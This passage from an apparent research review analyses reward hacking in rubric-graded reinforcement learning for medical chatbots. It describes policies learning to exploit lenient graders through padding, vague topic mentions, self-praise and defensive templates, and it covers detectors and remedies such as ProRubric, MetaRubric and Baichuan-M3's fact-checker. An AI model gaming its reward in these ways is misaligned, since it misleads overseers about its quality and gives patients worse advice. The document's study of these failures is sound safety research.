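By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, no panel member could find about two-thirds of what the policy had just "learned" to do in its answers. This share started at 39%, although the grader wrongly credited only 10.3% of criteria before training. The two figures differ because the untrained policy earned only about a quarter of the available reward from the panel. Most verdicts should therefore have been "not met", which makes the false credits a much larger share of the credits than of all verdicts.

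The rate is a share, so it can rise because false credits become more common or because genuine improvements become rarer. Both seem to have happened. The number of false credits grew during training, and the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then declined to 0.36 by step 450. GPT-4o-mini's reward rose throughout.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026), which also compares a training grader with a stronger one, points out that a fixed bias shifts a grader's whole curve by a constant, so simple leniency would not produce this pattern. The two curves diverge only if the policy's answers change in ways that the graders judge differently. The paper's measure, the *overclaim fraction*, is the share of all criteria that the training grader accepts and the stronger one rejects, whether or not the credit is new.

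HealthBench gave a check with different questions, physician-written criteria and another grader, GPT-4.1. The scores below are percentages on 1,000 of its conversations.

| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 300 | 28.2 | 31.7 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

Under the weak grader, the score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. (The paper's text says 25%, but the scores in its table give 19%.) Under the strong grader, the score rose until about step 350 and then levelled off. By itself, the weak grader's 1.5-point drop would be weak evidence, because Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once and two apparently identical runs by Gunjal and colleagues differed by 1.3 points. But the panel's reward also fell late in the same run, which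 makes chance a less likely explanation.

The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved early and still finished 6 points above its starting score. The weak grader's mistakes wasted the second half of the training and left this policy about 4 points behind the other one. Gao and colleagues saw a similar pattern of over-optimisation in their experiments, with a real gain followed by a slow loss that didn't show in the proxy score.

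Larger models also exploited the grader. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o-mini medical run on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. These earned more reward from the panel than the 7-billion-parameter model, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. All three models are old and small compared with those companies now deploy, so it is unclear whether a frontier model would exploit a weak grader faster or would have more real improvements to make first.

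Some of the "false" credits were presumably deserved, because the panel's unanimous rejections matched medical experts' verdicts only about as well as its members' individual verdicts did. The panel could also wrongly give credit, which would be harder to notice. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of grader errors in reinforcement learning, describes an experiment in which policies trained with reasoning models as graders learned to produce answers that also fooled the stronger "gold" grader reserved for evaluation. One such policy won 89.6% of its comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. If something like this happened in the medical runs, the true exploitation rate would be higher than the measured one.

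### What graders wrongly accept

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from their four main runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the graders' explanations and wrote one sentence on why the training grader had wrongly given credit. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into types. The examples in the table are made up.

| Type of error | Share | Criterion | Text that wrongly earns credit |
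|---|---|---|---|
| Partial satisfaction | 36.0% | Gives the dose of paracetamol and the minimum time between doses | The dose alone |
| Inferred content | 34.6% | Tells the parent to seek urgent care if the child is hard to wake | "Keep a close eye on her and trust your instincts" |
| Loose matching | 29.4% | Warns against aspirin because of Reye's syndrome | "Be careful with medicines in young children" |

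The most common error by far, at 32.9% of all cases, was marking a two-part requirement as met when the answer satisfied only one part. The grader's instructions already told it to answer "not met" if any part was missing, so a clearer instruction may not help much. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements, as *RubricArmor* recommends, would remove the opportunity for this error. About half of the inferred-content cases were subtler than the one in the table. In these, the answer made the main claim but left out a required reason or qualification, such as why a child should come back in two days.

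GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both graders and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect general limits of rubric grading rather than the weaknesses of one model. That may be right, but GPT-5.4 was also on the panel, and its instructions assumed that the training grader was wrong. If the panel had been too strict and rejected a reasonable paraphrase, the case would still have been counted as a grader error, probably as inferred content.

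A policy can benefit from such errors by vaguely mentioning more of the topics that a rubric might cover. The change in answer length is consistent with this: in the medical runs, the average answer became 4.1 times as long under GPT-4o-mini and 2.8 times as long under GPT-OSS-120B. The parent needs to be told "do not give aspirin", but a grader that matches loosely gives the same credit for "be careful with medicines".

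### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Having three frontier models judge every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal that a developer could compute from the policy alone. They call it the *self-internalization gap*.

They put the rubric into the policy's prompt and sampled ten answers to each of 300 questions. For each answer, they computed the average log-probability per token under the same policy twice, once with the rubric in the prompt and once with only the question. The gap is

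Δ = average of [log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it].

Suppose the answers' average log-probability per token is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it. Then Δ = −0.3, and a typical token of a rubric-guided answer is about 74% as likely (exp(−0.3)) without the rubric as with it. As training makes the policy write as if it had the rubric, Δ rises towards zero.

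This is informative only if the rubric-guided answers are good, at least by the rubric's standards, and they were. The panel gave the untrained medical policy 0.75 with the rubric in its prompt and 0.25 without it. (Many criteria state the fact that the answer should contain, so the policy could often just copy it.) The guided answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout the run with GPT-4o-mini, so the target didn't deteriorate along with the policy.

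In all four main runs, Δ followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under GPT-4o-mini, Δ peaked in the middle of training and then stalled or reversed, while under GPT-OSS-120B it kept closing. Answer length can't explain this difference, because answers lengthened most in the runs where Δ stalled. The training reward was highest at or near the end of every run, so it didn't reveal the stalls or reversals.

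A developer could therefore stop training when Δ peaks. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, across all three policy sizes, this rule would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward relative to the best possible stopping point. Picking the checkpoint with the highest training reward would have lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. Those losses are all small, so the rule's main benefit here would be saving computing time. The rule would be more valuable with a grader that did more damage, but nobody has shown that Δ works equally well in that case. Δ also measures only how fully the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it cannot reveal that a criterion is medically wrong.

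### Planting a bias in the grader

In ordinary training, nobody knows which of a grader's preferences a policy is exploiting, or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by planting a preference themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses the reward

R = clean score + 0.5 × b,

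where the clean score is an ordinary rubric score between 0 and 1. A second grader looks for one chosen feature in the answer, and b is 1 if it finds the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the feature is self-praise. A good answer with a clean score of 0.7 gets 0.7. A worse answer, with a clean score of 0.4, gets 0.9 if it ends by announcing that it has covered the question thoroughly and accurately. GRPO then reinforces the worse answer.

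Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench conversations with the clean score alone and then with one bonus at a time. Qwen3.5-27B did both grading jobs. They considered exploitation to have started at the step when the bonus began to inflate the average reward noticeably and the feature had become common among the top-scoring answers.

| Training reward | HealthBench score afterwards | Exploitation began at step |
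|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 42.8 | – |
| Clean score only | 47.4 | – |
| Bonus for a stock closing phrase such as "feel free to ask" | 44.4 | 91 |
| Bonus for a warm, reassuring tone | 43.2 | 68 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 460 |

The policy never learned to exploit a bonus for a rigid format, or the tone bonus in a parallel set of runs on general instruction-following. It exploited the other six of the eight planted biases.

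Policies took longest to exploit the self-praise bonus, which did by far the most harm. Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how often each feature occurred in good answers early in training. In the first 60 steps, the odds that an answer had a warm tone were about the same whether or not the answer was good (an odds ratio of 1.02). Self-praise was less common in good answers (an odds ratio of 0.57), so training on quality held it back for a while. The same association might explain the harm, since a policy that learns to praise itself moves towards the kind of answer that was already worse, but this is a guess. The pattern in the delays also rests on only six runs.

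Planting a bias in the grader gives much better evidence about causes than watching an ordinary grader. The runs that ended at 47.4 and 36.1 differed only in the bonus, so apart from chance differences between runs, the bonus caused the fall. The experiment also shows that a 4-billion-parameter policy can find a flaw in the grader without any hint that the flaw exists.

The experiment can't show whether ordinary graders reward self-praise, or by how much. A bonus worth half of a perfect score, given every time for one easily produced feature, is probably a much stronger incentive than most natural biases. Reducing the closing-phrase bonus from 0.5 to 0.3 delayed exploitation from step 91 to step 133 but did not prevent it. A bias of 0.02 might never matter within a normal training run, and natural biases also occur together, so they can partly cancel or reinforce each other. The 11-point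 difference therefore shows what can happen, but it isn't an estimate of the effect in practice.

Here too, "clean" means only that nobody added a bonus. The scores still reflect any biases Qwen3.5-27B already had. Two of the researchers scored a sample of answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean scores by 0.095 on average. That is close enough to trust the broad trends, but the grader could still have smaller biases that the researchers might share.

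Because they knew when exploitation began, Wang and colleagues could also test ways of detecting it. They built an agent that reads the training logs, including the questions, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not the clean score. It compares early answers with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what changed, and narrows down the step when the change began. It detected exploitation in all six affected runs and placed the start of self-praise on HealthBench at step 454, six steps early. A simpler monitor that examined a fixed sample of steps one at a time missed all three HealthBench runs. A friendly closing line becomes suspicious only when nearly every answer has one. The test left out runs without exploitation, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

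### Credit for content that isn't there

A patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule depends on the region. One criterion requires the reply to ask where the patient lives. The reply says only that guidelines differ between regions and gives no schedule. The grader marks the criterion as met. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) call this *vacuous credit*, meaning credit for information or an action that is completely absent from the answer. It overlaps with the inferred content and loose matching that Mahmoud and colleagues found, but Fan and Yoon tested for it by removing text.

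They took 1,000 answers from training that had earned credit for a particular criterion. GPT-5.5 made two edited copies of each. It removed everything needed to meet the criterion from one copy, leaving the generic statements, and removed only the generic statements from the other. The table shows how often the grader still gave credit.

| Grader | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
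|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

A careful grader would have withdrawn nearly all the credit in the middle column. The result depends on GPT-5.5 deleting everything relevant, because any relevant content it missed would make the graders look worse than they are. These graders would often have given the same credit without the required content, so the policy had little reason to keep it. The original answers may well have contained that content, though, so the figures don't show that 70% to 82% of all credits were given for missing content.

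GPT-5.4-mini is much newer than GPT-4o-mini and withdrew credit more often, but it wasn't a safe training grader either. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench conversations using either grader, the training reward rose while the score from a panel of three stronger models fell.

Their remedy, also called MetaRubric, replaces the single verdict on each criterion with three scores between 0 and 1. *Satisfaction* is how well the answer fulfils the requirement, *coverage* is whether the required information or action is present, and *support* is whether the answer and the permitted evidence back it up. The criterion's final score is the lowest of the three. If the stent reply got 0.9 for satisfaction, 0 for coverage and 0.6 for support, its final score would be 0, whereas a grader asked only about satisfaction would have given it 0.9. Naming a wrong dose would count as coverage but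 fail on satisfaction. The same grader assigns all three scores, so the remedy assumes that the grader judges presence more reliably when asked about it separately.

Other parts of the method rely less on that assumption. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, reads only the policy's answer and then answers multiple-choice questions about facts it should contain. This adds a reward that a grader's opinion can't inflate. Fan and Yoon also pair each training question with a copy that changes one relevant fact, such as the patient's age, so that a generic reply can't satisfy both rubrics. Between stages of training, the system rewrites vague criteria and gives more weight to the kinds the policy keeps failing.

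The table compares MetaRubric with ordinary GRPO on PubMedQA and HealthBench Hard. PubMedQA asks yes/no/maybe questions about medical abstracts and has fixed answers. The HealthBench Hard figures are for accuracy alone. "Best alternative" is the highest score among three other training algorithms.

| Policy and test | Untrained | GRPO | Best alternative | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, PubMedQA | 52.6 | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
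| Qwen3-8B, PubMedQA | 44.2 | 70.0 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-e2b, PubMedQA | 48.0 | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench Hard | 8.8 | 10.6 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, HealthBench Hard | 4.2 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-e2b, HealthBench Hard | 11.2 | 13.1 | 14.9 | 15.7 |

MetaRubric beats the best alternative by at most 1.8 points, and it scores slightly lower for Qwen3-4B on HealthBench Hard. Fan and Yoon emphasise its gains over GRPO, which reach 20.4 points on PubMedQA, but changing the training algorithm produced most of that improvement.

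The checks for missing content account for only part of the benefit. Removing them lowered Qwen3-4B's HealthBench Hard score by 1.2 points, while freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered it by 3.2. Repeating the deletion test with the three scores would show more directly whether they stop vacuous credit. Fan and Yoon trained each configuration only once, so a second run could reverse the smaller differences in the table.

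## Can an accurate grader still reward worse advice?

A grader can apply every criterion correctly and still train a policy to give worse answers, because no rubric covers everything that can make an answer bad. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the panel's score rose along with the training reward, so the policy really was meeting more criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel's models compare its answers without the rubric to check whether they were better overall.

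### The same judges with and without the rubric

For 500 medical prompts, they paired an answer from the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with one from the policy at the end of training. The panel's three models judged each pair against the prompt's rubric. In a separate comparison, the same models received only the question and the two answers, and rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then overall. They rated each pair in both orders to cancel any bias toward the first answer.

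With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. The table shows the average ratings without the rubric. The last column gives the changes when the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench conversations. (A few changes differ by 0.01 from what the rounded ratings give.)

| Quality | Original model | After training | Change | Change on HealthBench |
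|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Grader error can't explain the reversal, since the same three models made both judgements. A better training grader did reduce the decline in overall quality in the medical runs, from 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini to 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B, according to ratings that appear to come from GPT-5.4 alone. But replacing GPT-OSS-120B with the panel itself would probably not have eliminated the remaining decline, because the panel also favoured the trained policy when it used the rubric.

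### Points for including something

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the balance of the rubrics. They used a language model to sort the 12,956 criteria for these prompts by what the grader has to check. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and more than half of that was for stating a specific fact. Criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group. The imbalance is understandable, because a rubric's author can list the facts a good answer should contain but not every way an answer might be false, misleading or irrelevant.

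The policy's score on the first group of criteria, which carried most of the points, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the second group slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was on safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Yet the judges without the rubric rated the answers no safer than before. A recommendation to see a doctor can be added to almost any reply, including one that gives bad advice to the parent of a feverish child.

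The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues counted factual claims in the answers to 200 prompts at eight points in training. They compared answers only with earlier and later answers to the same prompt, because hard questions tend to produce both low scores and many errors, which would hide the pattern. Answers that met more of the criteria that reward including something also tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false ones (0.20). The correlation with the *share* of claims that were false was almost exactly zero.

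These answers seem to contain more errors mainly because they contain more claims. Suppose one claim in ten is false. An answer with 20 claims has two false ones, and an answer with 50 has five. On the judges' scale, an answer with one or two errors got a 5 for factual correctness, and an answer with five or more got a 1. The policy's rating could therefore drop several points even if the share of false claims stayed the same. The parent would still be worse off with the longer answer, because she might act on any of the five errors.

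This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. Length, claims and rubric scores all rose during training, so they would be correlated even if none caused the others. A proper test would change the balance of the rubric and train again. Rubric training doesn't always lengthen answers. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the average answer shrank from 683 tokens to 364 with their 29 reusable criteria, and to 425 with human-written rubrics. Their criteria came from HealthBench, which gives more weight to penalties, so the shorter answers fit the proposed cause, but their method also differed in other ways.

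### Can the judges be trusted without a rubric?

The judges who saw no rubric still had instructions that favoured short answers. They were told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Conciseness was also one of the five qualities. Without such a correction, model judges often favour longer answers. In *RubricArmor*'s experiments, a rival rubric method led on raw win rates for one policy but fell behind once the comparison controlled for length and style.

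*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a similar comparison with other models as judges. Each judge saw two anonymous answers without a rubric, and its instructions covered usefulness, relevance, fit to the user and unnecessary length. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model's answer to that of a model trained on rubrics, excluding ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

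| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |

In science, the two judges reached opposite conclusions about the same answers. The researchers think the extra completeness outweighed the added length for DeepSeek-V4-Pro but not for GPT-5.6 Luna. The claim that "judges without the rubric prefer the original" therefore means little unless we know which judges were used and what instructions they were given. The claim is better supported in medicine, where five models from four developers agreed across the two experiments. But both sets of instructions mentioned length, and no physician compared the answers.

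The result may also not apply to the models that companies deploy. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small policy on model-written rubrics, and a stronger policy might write equally long answers with fewer errors. Physician-written criteria, such as HealthBench's, might also do less damage as a reward, but Mahmoud and colleagues used them only for testing.

### Why the HealthBench score rose anyway

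In the same run that lowered the judges' ratings, the HealthBench score rose from 21.2% to 30.8%. Both can be true because HealthBench is itself a rubric, with 76.1% of its weight on criteria for including something and 22.5% on criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content. A more complete answer meets more of the inclusion criteria and loses little for being longer. HealthBench was a good independent check on GPT-4o-mini's mistakes, but it is a much weaker check on a bias towards completeness, which its own criteria share.

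The two ways of judging disagreed less on HealthBench than on the other prompts. Leaving out ties, 718 conversations remained.

| | Judges without the rubric preferred the original | Judges without the rubric preferred the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Rubric favoured the original** | 170 | 61 |
| **Rubric favoured the trained policy** | 237 | 250 |

In about a third of these conversations, training improved the answer on both the checklist and the judges' comparison of whole answers. In another third, the trained policy scored higher on the checklist but lost the comparison.

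One response is to adjust HealthBench scores for length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the procedure, which comes from HealthBench Professional. If s is an answer's score between 0 and 1 and ℓ is its length in characters, then

adjusted score = s − c(ℓ − 2,000),

where c is 0.0000294 for HealthBench Professional and 0.0000784 for HealthBench Hard. Each extra 1,000 characters thus costs 2.9 or 7.8 percentage points. On HealthBench Hard, the adjusted scores were 25.25 for KMed-31B and 41.21 for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose average answers had about 4,100 and 1,700 characters. Undoing the adjustment gives about 42 and 39, so the choice of measure decides which model comes first.

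Mahmoud and colleagues' policy gained 9.6 points on HealthBench while its answers grew by 1,377 characters. By the same arithmetic, the smaller constant would reduce that gain by 4.0 points and the larger by 10.8, which is more than the whole gain. These are only rough estimates, because neither constant is meant for the ordinary HealthBench conversations. A length adjustment also subtracts as many points for mentioning a necessary danger sign as for padding of the same length.

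### Easy points for a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum. When the reward adds up separate criteria, points for easy ones can make up for missing the one that matters most. Here is a made-up rubric for the two-year-old's fever, with two replies. The first is short and urgent where it needs to be, while the second is long and never mentions that a child who is hard to wake needs help at once.

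| Group | Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Urgent care if the child is hard to wake | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Urgency | What to do if she stops drinking | 3 | Met | Met |
| Home care | Offer small drinks often | 2 | Met | Met |
| Home care | Paracetamol dose for her weight | 3 | Met | Met |
| Background | Common causes of fever | 2 | Not met | Met |
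| Background | How long such fevers last | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Background | How to take a temperature | 2 | Not met | Met |
| | **Weighted sum** | **19** | **13/19 = 0.68** | **14/19 = 0.74** |

The long reply scores higher than the short one although it leaves out the most important advice. The grader made no mistake, and the critical criterion has the highest weight. GRPO would favour the long reply, and a policy can learn to add background much more easily than to recognise an emergency.

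The researchers tested this incentive by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how a weighted-sum reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without analysing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from a harmless paraphrase.

They then trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical rubrics, three times with different random seeds, and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to grade the results on two parts of HealthBench. *Coverage* is the score on the criteria written for each conversation. *Appropriateness* is the score on the consensus criteria, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a separate set of runs, most of the drop in appropriateness came within the first 50 of 300 training steps.

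In one test conversation, the user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged that the reply failed both of the physicians' criteria. One required a referral that was urgent enough and not lost in a wordy answer. The other required the reply to ask for the missing details or cover the likely situations.

### Criteria that must hold together

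The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical decision. The researchers call these *protocol-level* rubrics. A group earns its full weight if the answer meets all its criteria and nothing otherwise:

R = (total weight of the groups in which every criterion holds) / (total weight of all groups).

In the fever example, the short reply keeps its 13 points because it completes the urgency and home-care groups. The long reply loses all the points in the urgency group, including the 3 for advice on drinking, and drops to 11/19, or 0.58. The short reply now correctly ranks above the long one.

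Grouping also changes how much the policy gains from learning one thing at a time. Suppose it mentions the hard-to-wake sign in only one answer in ten. Under the weighted sum, always giving the advice on drinking adds 3 points. Under grouping, it adds only 0.8 points on average (8 × 0.1, if the two are independent), because most answers still omit the sign and fail the group.

Each group also has a *failure clause*, a sentence describing something that makes the group fail even if the reply meets all its criteria. Suppose a third reply meets all seven criteria but mentions the hard-to-wake sign only after pages of background. It would score 19/19 under the weighted sum and under grouping alone. If the urgency group's failure clause says the group fails when a reply delays urgent care, the score drops to 11/19. In practice, a model writes each group and its failure clause as one description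 before training, and the grader gives one verdict per description.

The table gives the medical results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three runs for each trained policy.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum answer length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 |
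| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the weighted sum had lost, without losing coverage. A single overall rating of the whole rubric did as well and needs no grouping. Gunjal and colleagues also got better results with an overall rating than with fixed weights. The evidence therefore supports giving up separate scores for each criterion more strongly than it supports ProRubric's way of grouping them.

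Length alone doesn't explain the loss. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely helped, and ProRubric's answers were more appropriate than these shortened ones despite being longer. Changing the weights didn't help either, but it turned only 2.6% of the criteria into penalties, so it hardly tests Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation.

The two explanations are compatible. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss, so the way they are added up matters. Part of the remaining loss may come from faults that no criterion mentions. The failure clauses are meant to cover some of those faults, and removing them lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points.

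Points gained in one group can also still make up for points lost in another. In the fever example, one more background criterion worth 3 points would put the long reply ahead again, 14 to 13. A published ProRubric example about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident has the same weakness. Its group on recognising an emergency is worth 59 of 233 points, half as many as the group on possible causes. A reply that failed to send the patient for urgent care could still earn 75% of the reward.

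The measured fall in appropriateness depends heavily on the judge. It was 19 points instead of 28 when GPT-5.6 Luna was the judge, and 8 with a model related to the training grader. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians slightly less than they agree with one another. By contrast, every reward that Motwani and colleagues tried on Qwen3-4B raised the model's score on the consensus criteria. Their set-up differed in several ways, including the grader, so it is hard to say what prevented a fall, but their results show that a fall is not inevitable.

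Imitation also did surprisingly well. A copy of Qwen3-4B trained to imitate RubricHub's published answers, each the best of six by rubric score, scored 66.3 for appropriateness and about the same as ProRubric on HealthBench. However, it lost 5.7 points on MedQA, and imitation came last in Gunjal and colleagues' comparison.

Other researchers have changed the sum in different ways. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) describes a graph of how criteria depend on each other, so that an answer gets less credit for a point whose prerequisite is missing. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) deals with graders that score how fully each criterion is met instead of giving a yes or no. If meeting one criterion raises the grader's score by 0.8 and meeting another raises it by 0.3, the first counts for more even when their weights are equal.

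A stricter rule lets one failure cancel everything else. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), an answer gets no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* uses a similar rule for testing, and any safety-critical error sets the score to zero. Either rule could give the long reply about the fever a zero. But a strict rule can also leave GRPO with little to learn from. When the ProRubric researchers merged all the criteria into one group, about two-thirds of the sets of answers that GRPO compared had identical rewards.

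## Can better rewards prevent these failures?

Besides changing how the criteria add up, developers have tried to fix these failures by changing what the reward measures, which criteria it uses and when those criteria are written. The Chinese company Baichuan, for example, trained a medical model on rubrics, reported what had gone wrong, and gave the next model a different reward.

### Baichuan's two models

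*Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes the earlier model, M2, which has 32 billion parameters. M2 practised on simulated patients whose scripts combined de-identified medical records with a personality and a social background, so a patient short of money might resist an expensive treatment. Another model wrote the rubrics after training on examples in which medical experts chose the criteria and weighted each from −10 to 10. GPT-4.1 compared that model's rubrics with the experts' on 100 test cases and found 92.7% agreement. But criteria counted as agreeing if they assessed the same thing, so this check might miss a wrong dose in a rubric.

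M2 scored above 32 on HealthBench Hard, which its developers say only GPT-5 had done before. But *Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, February 2026) reported that the method had been highly prone to reward hacking. The model padded its answers, fell back on defensive templates and invented details. Once it met the common criteria, it gained the remaining points by adding rarer clinical details, which made false statements more likely. The paper attributes the problem to writing rubrics from the question alone, because these rubrics never change and the model can learn their structure.

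The new model, M3, has 235 billion parameters and trains on two sets of criteria. One set is based only on the question and stays fixed, while the other also draws on the model's own earlier answers. A software agent looks for high-scoring answers with hidden faults and drafts a criterion against each fault, and a human expert decides whether to accept it. A new criterion takes effect only if many answers violate it, and the system retires it once violations have almost stopped.

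Suppose many high-scoring replies to the parent of the feverish two-year-old open with three paragraphs of disclaimers. The agent could propose the criterion "puts the danger signs before any general disclaimer", which the original rubric's author had no reason to include. Adding such criteria is a sensible response to unforeseen errors. But the experts review only the faults that the agent flags, and an old fault could return once its criterion is retired. Dou and colleagues report no experiment that isolates the effect of the changing criteria.

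### Paying for false claims

M3's other addition is a fact-checker. A small model splits each answer into claims, and a search agent looks for evidence in clinical guidelines and other medical sources. It labels each claim as supported, refuted or uncertain. Unlike an ordinary rubric grader, the fact-checker can catch a false statement that no criterion mentions, such as the one about potassium in the bicarbonate example.

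If the penalty is the share of claims that are false, a policy can reduce it without correcting anything. When 2 of an answer's 10 claims are false, the penalty is 0.2. Adding 10 true but useless claims halves the penalty to 0.1 and leaves both errors in the answer. A policy can also avoid the penalty by saying very little.

To discourage padding, Dou and colleagues merge claims with nearly the same meaning and weight the remaining ones. A claim's weight is its highest similarity to any sentence in the answer, as measured by an embedding model, which turns text into numbers that represent its meaning. The factuality score is then

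R_fact = −(total weight of refuted or uncertain claims) / (total weight of all claims).

If the ten extra claims reword existing ones, they merge and the penalty stays at about 0.2. If they are ten different facts with similar weights, the penalty still falls to about 0.1. The method therefore protects against repetition much better than against irrelevant facts. Dou and colleagues intend the weights to penalize errors in core statements more heavily, but the weights measure a claim's similarity to its sentence, not its medical importance. A dangerous dose in the middle of a long sentence could easily get a lower weight than "Fever is common in children", which matches its own sentence almost exactly.

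To keep the policy from saying too little, M3 applies the penalty in full only to answers that already do well on the rubric:

R = R_task + λ × R_fact, where λ = 1 / (1 + exp(−50 × (R_task − 0.85))).

The multiplier λ is 0.007 when the rubric reward, R_task, is 0.75 and 0.993 when it is 0.95. If a fifth of an answer's claims, by weight, are refuted or uncertain, R_fact is −0.2. An answer with a rubric reward of 0.70 then loses almost nothing, while one with 0.97 loses almost the full 0.2. The table adds two answers with rubric rewards between these.

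| Rubric reward | λ | Penalty | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| 0.97 | 0.998 | 0.20 | 0.77 |

The idea is to let the policy learn to give useful answers before punishing its mistakes. As a result, the fact-checker has almost no influence on training for questions where no answer reaches 0.75, and the policy may well make the most mistakes on those questions.

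In the middle rows, raising the rubric reward from 0.80 to 0.90 with the same share of errors *lowers* the total, because the penalty grows faster than the rubric reward. This can happen whenever more than 8% of the claims, by weight, are refuted or uncertain. A policy could in principle settle just below the threshold, where errors are penalized less, but there is no sign of this in M3's results.

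### What the fact-checker achieved

The table shows the developers' results on HealthBench conversations. The last two columns give the share of claims that the fact-checker labelled refuted or uncertain.

| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2 | 60.1 | 5.73% | 5.43% |
| M3 without the factuality reward | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning setting) | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

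The factuality reward cut refuted claims by nearly half and lowered the HealthBench score by 1.1 points, which is a good trade if the measurement is right. The company also says that M3 has the lowest overall hallucination rate, at 3.5%, but this depends on counting each uncertain claim as half an error, and GPT-5.2 had slightly fewer refuted claims.

A separate experiment trained models from the same checkpoint with three different rewards. With the rubric reward alone, the HealthBench score reached about 0.68, but the hallucination rate rose to 8%. A constant penalty on the share of false claims reduced hallucinations but severely lowered the HealthBench score. The full method reduced the hallucination rate to about 3.5% and kept the score near 0.665. The full method changed both the weighting and the timing of the penalty, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped.

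Dou and colleagues also probed M3's knowledge and compared its claims with what it appeared to hold true. After the factuality training, 44.9% of the refuted claims matched that knowledge, a larger share than before. They conclude that training mainly removed false statements the model had the knowledge to avoid, and did not teach it new medicine. Errors from wrong knowledge are therefore likely to remain.

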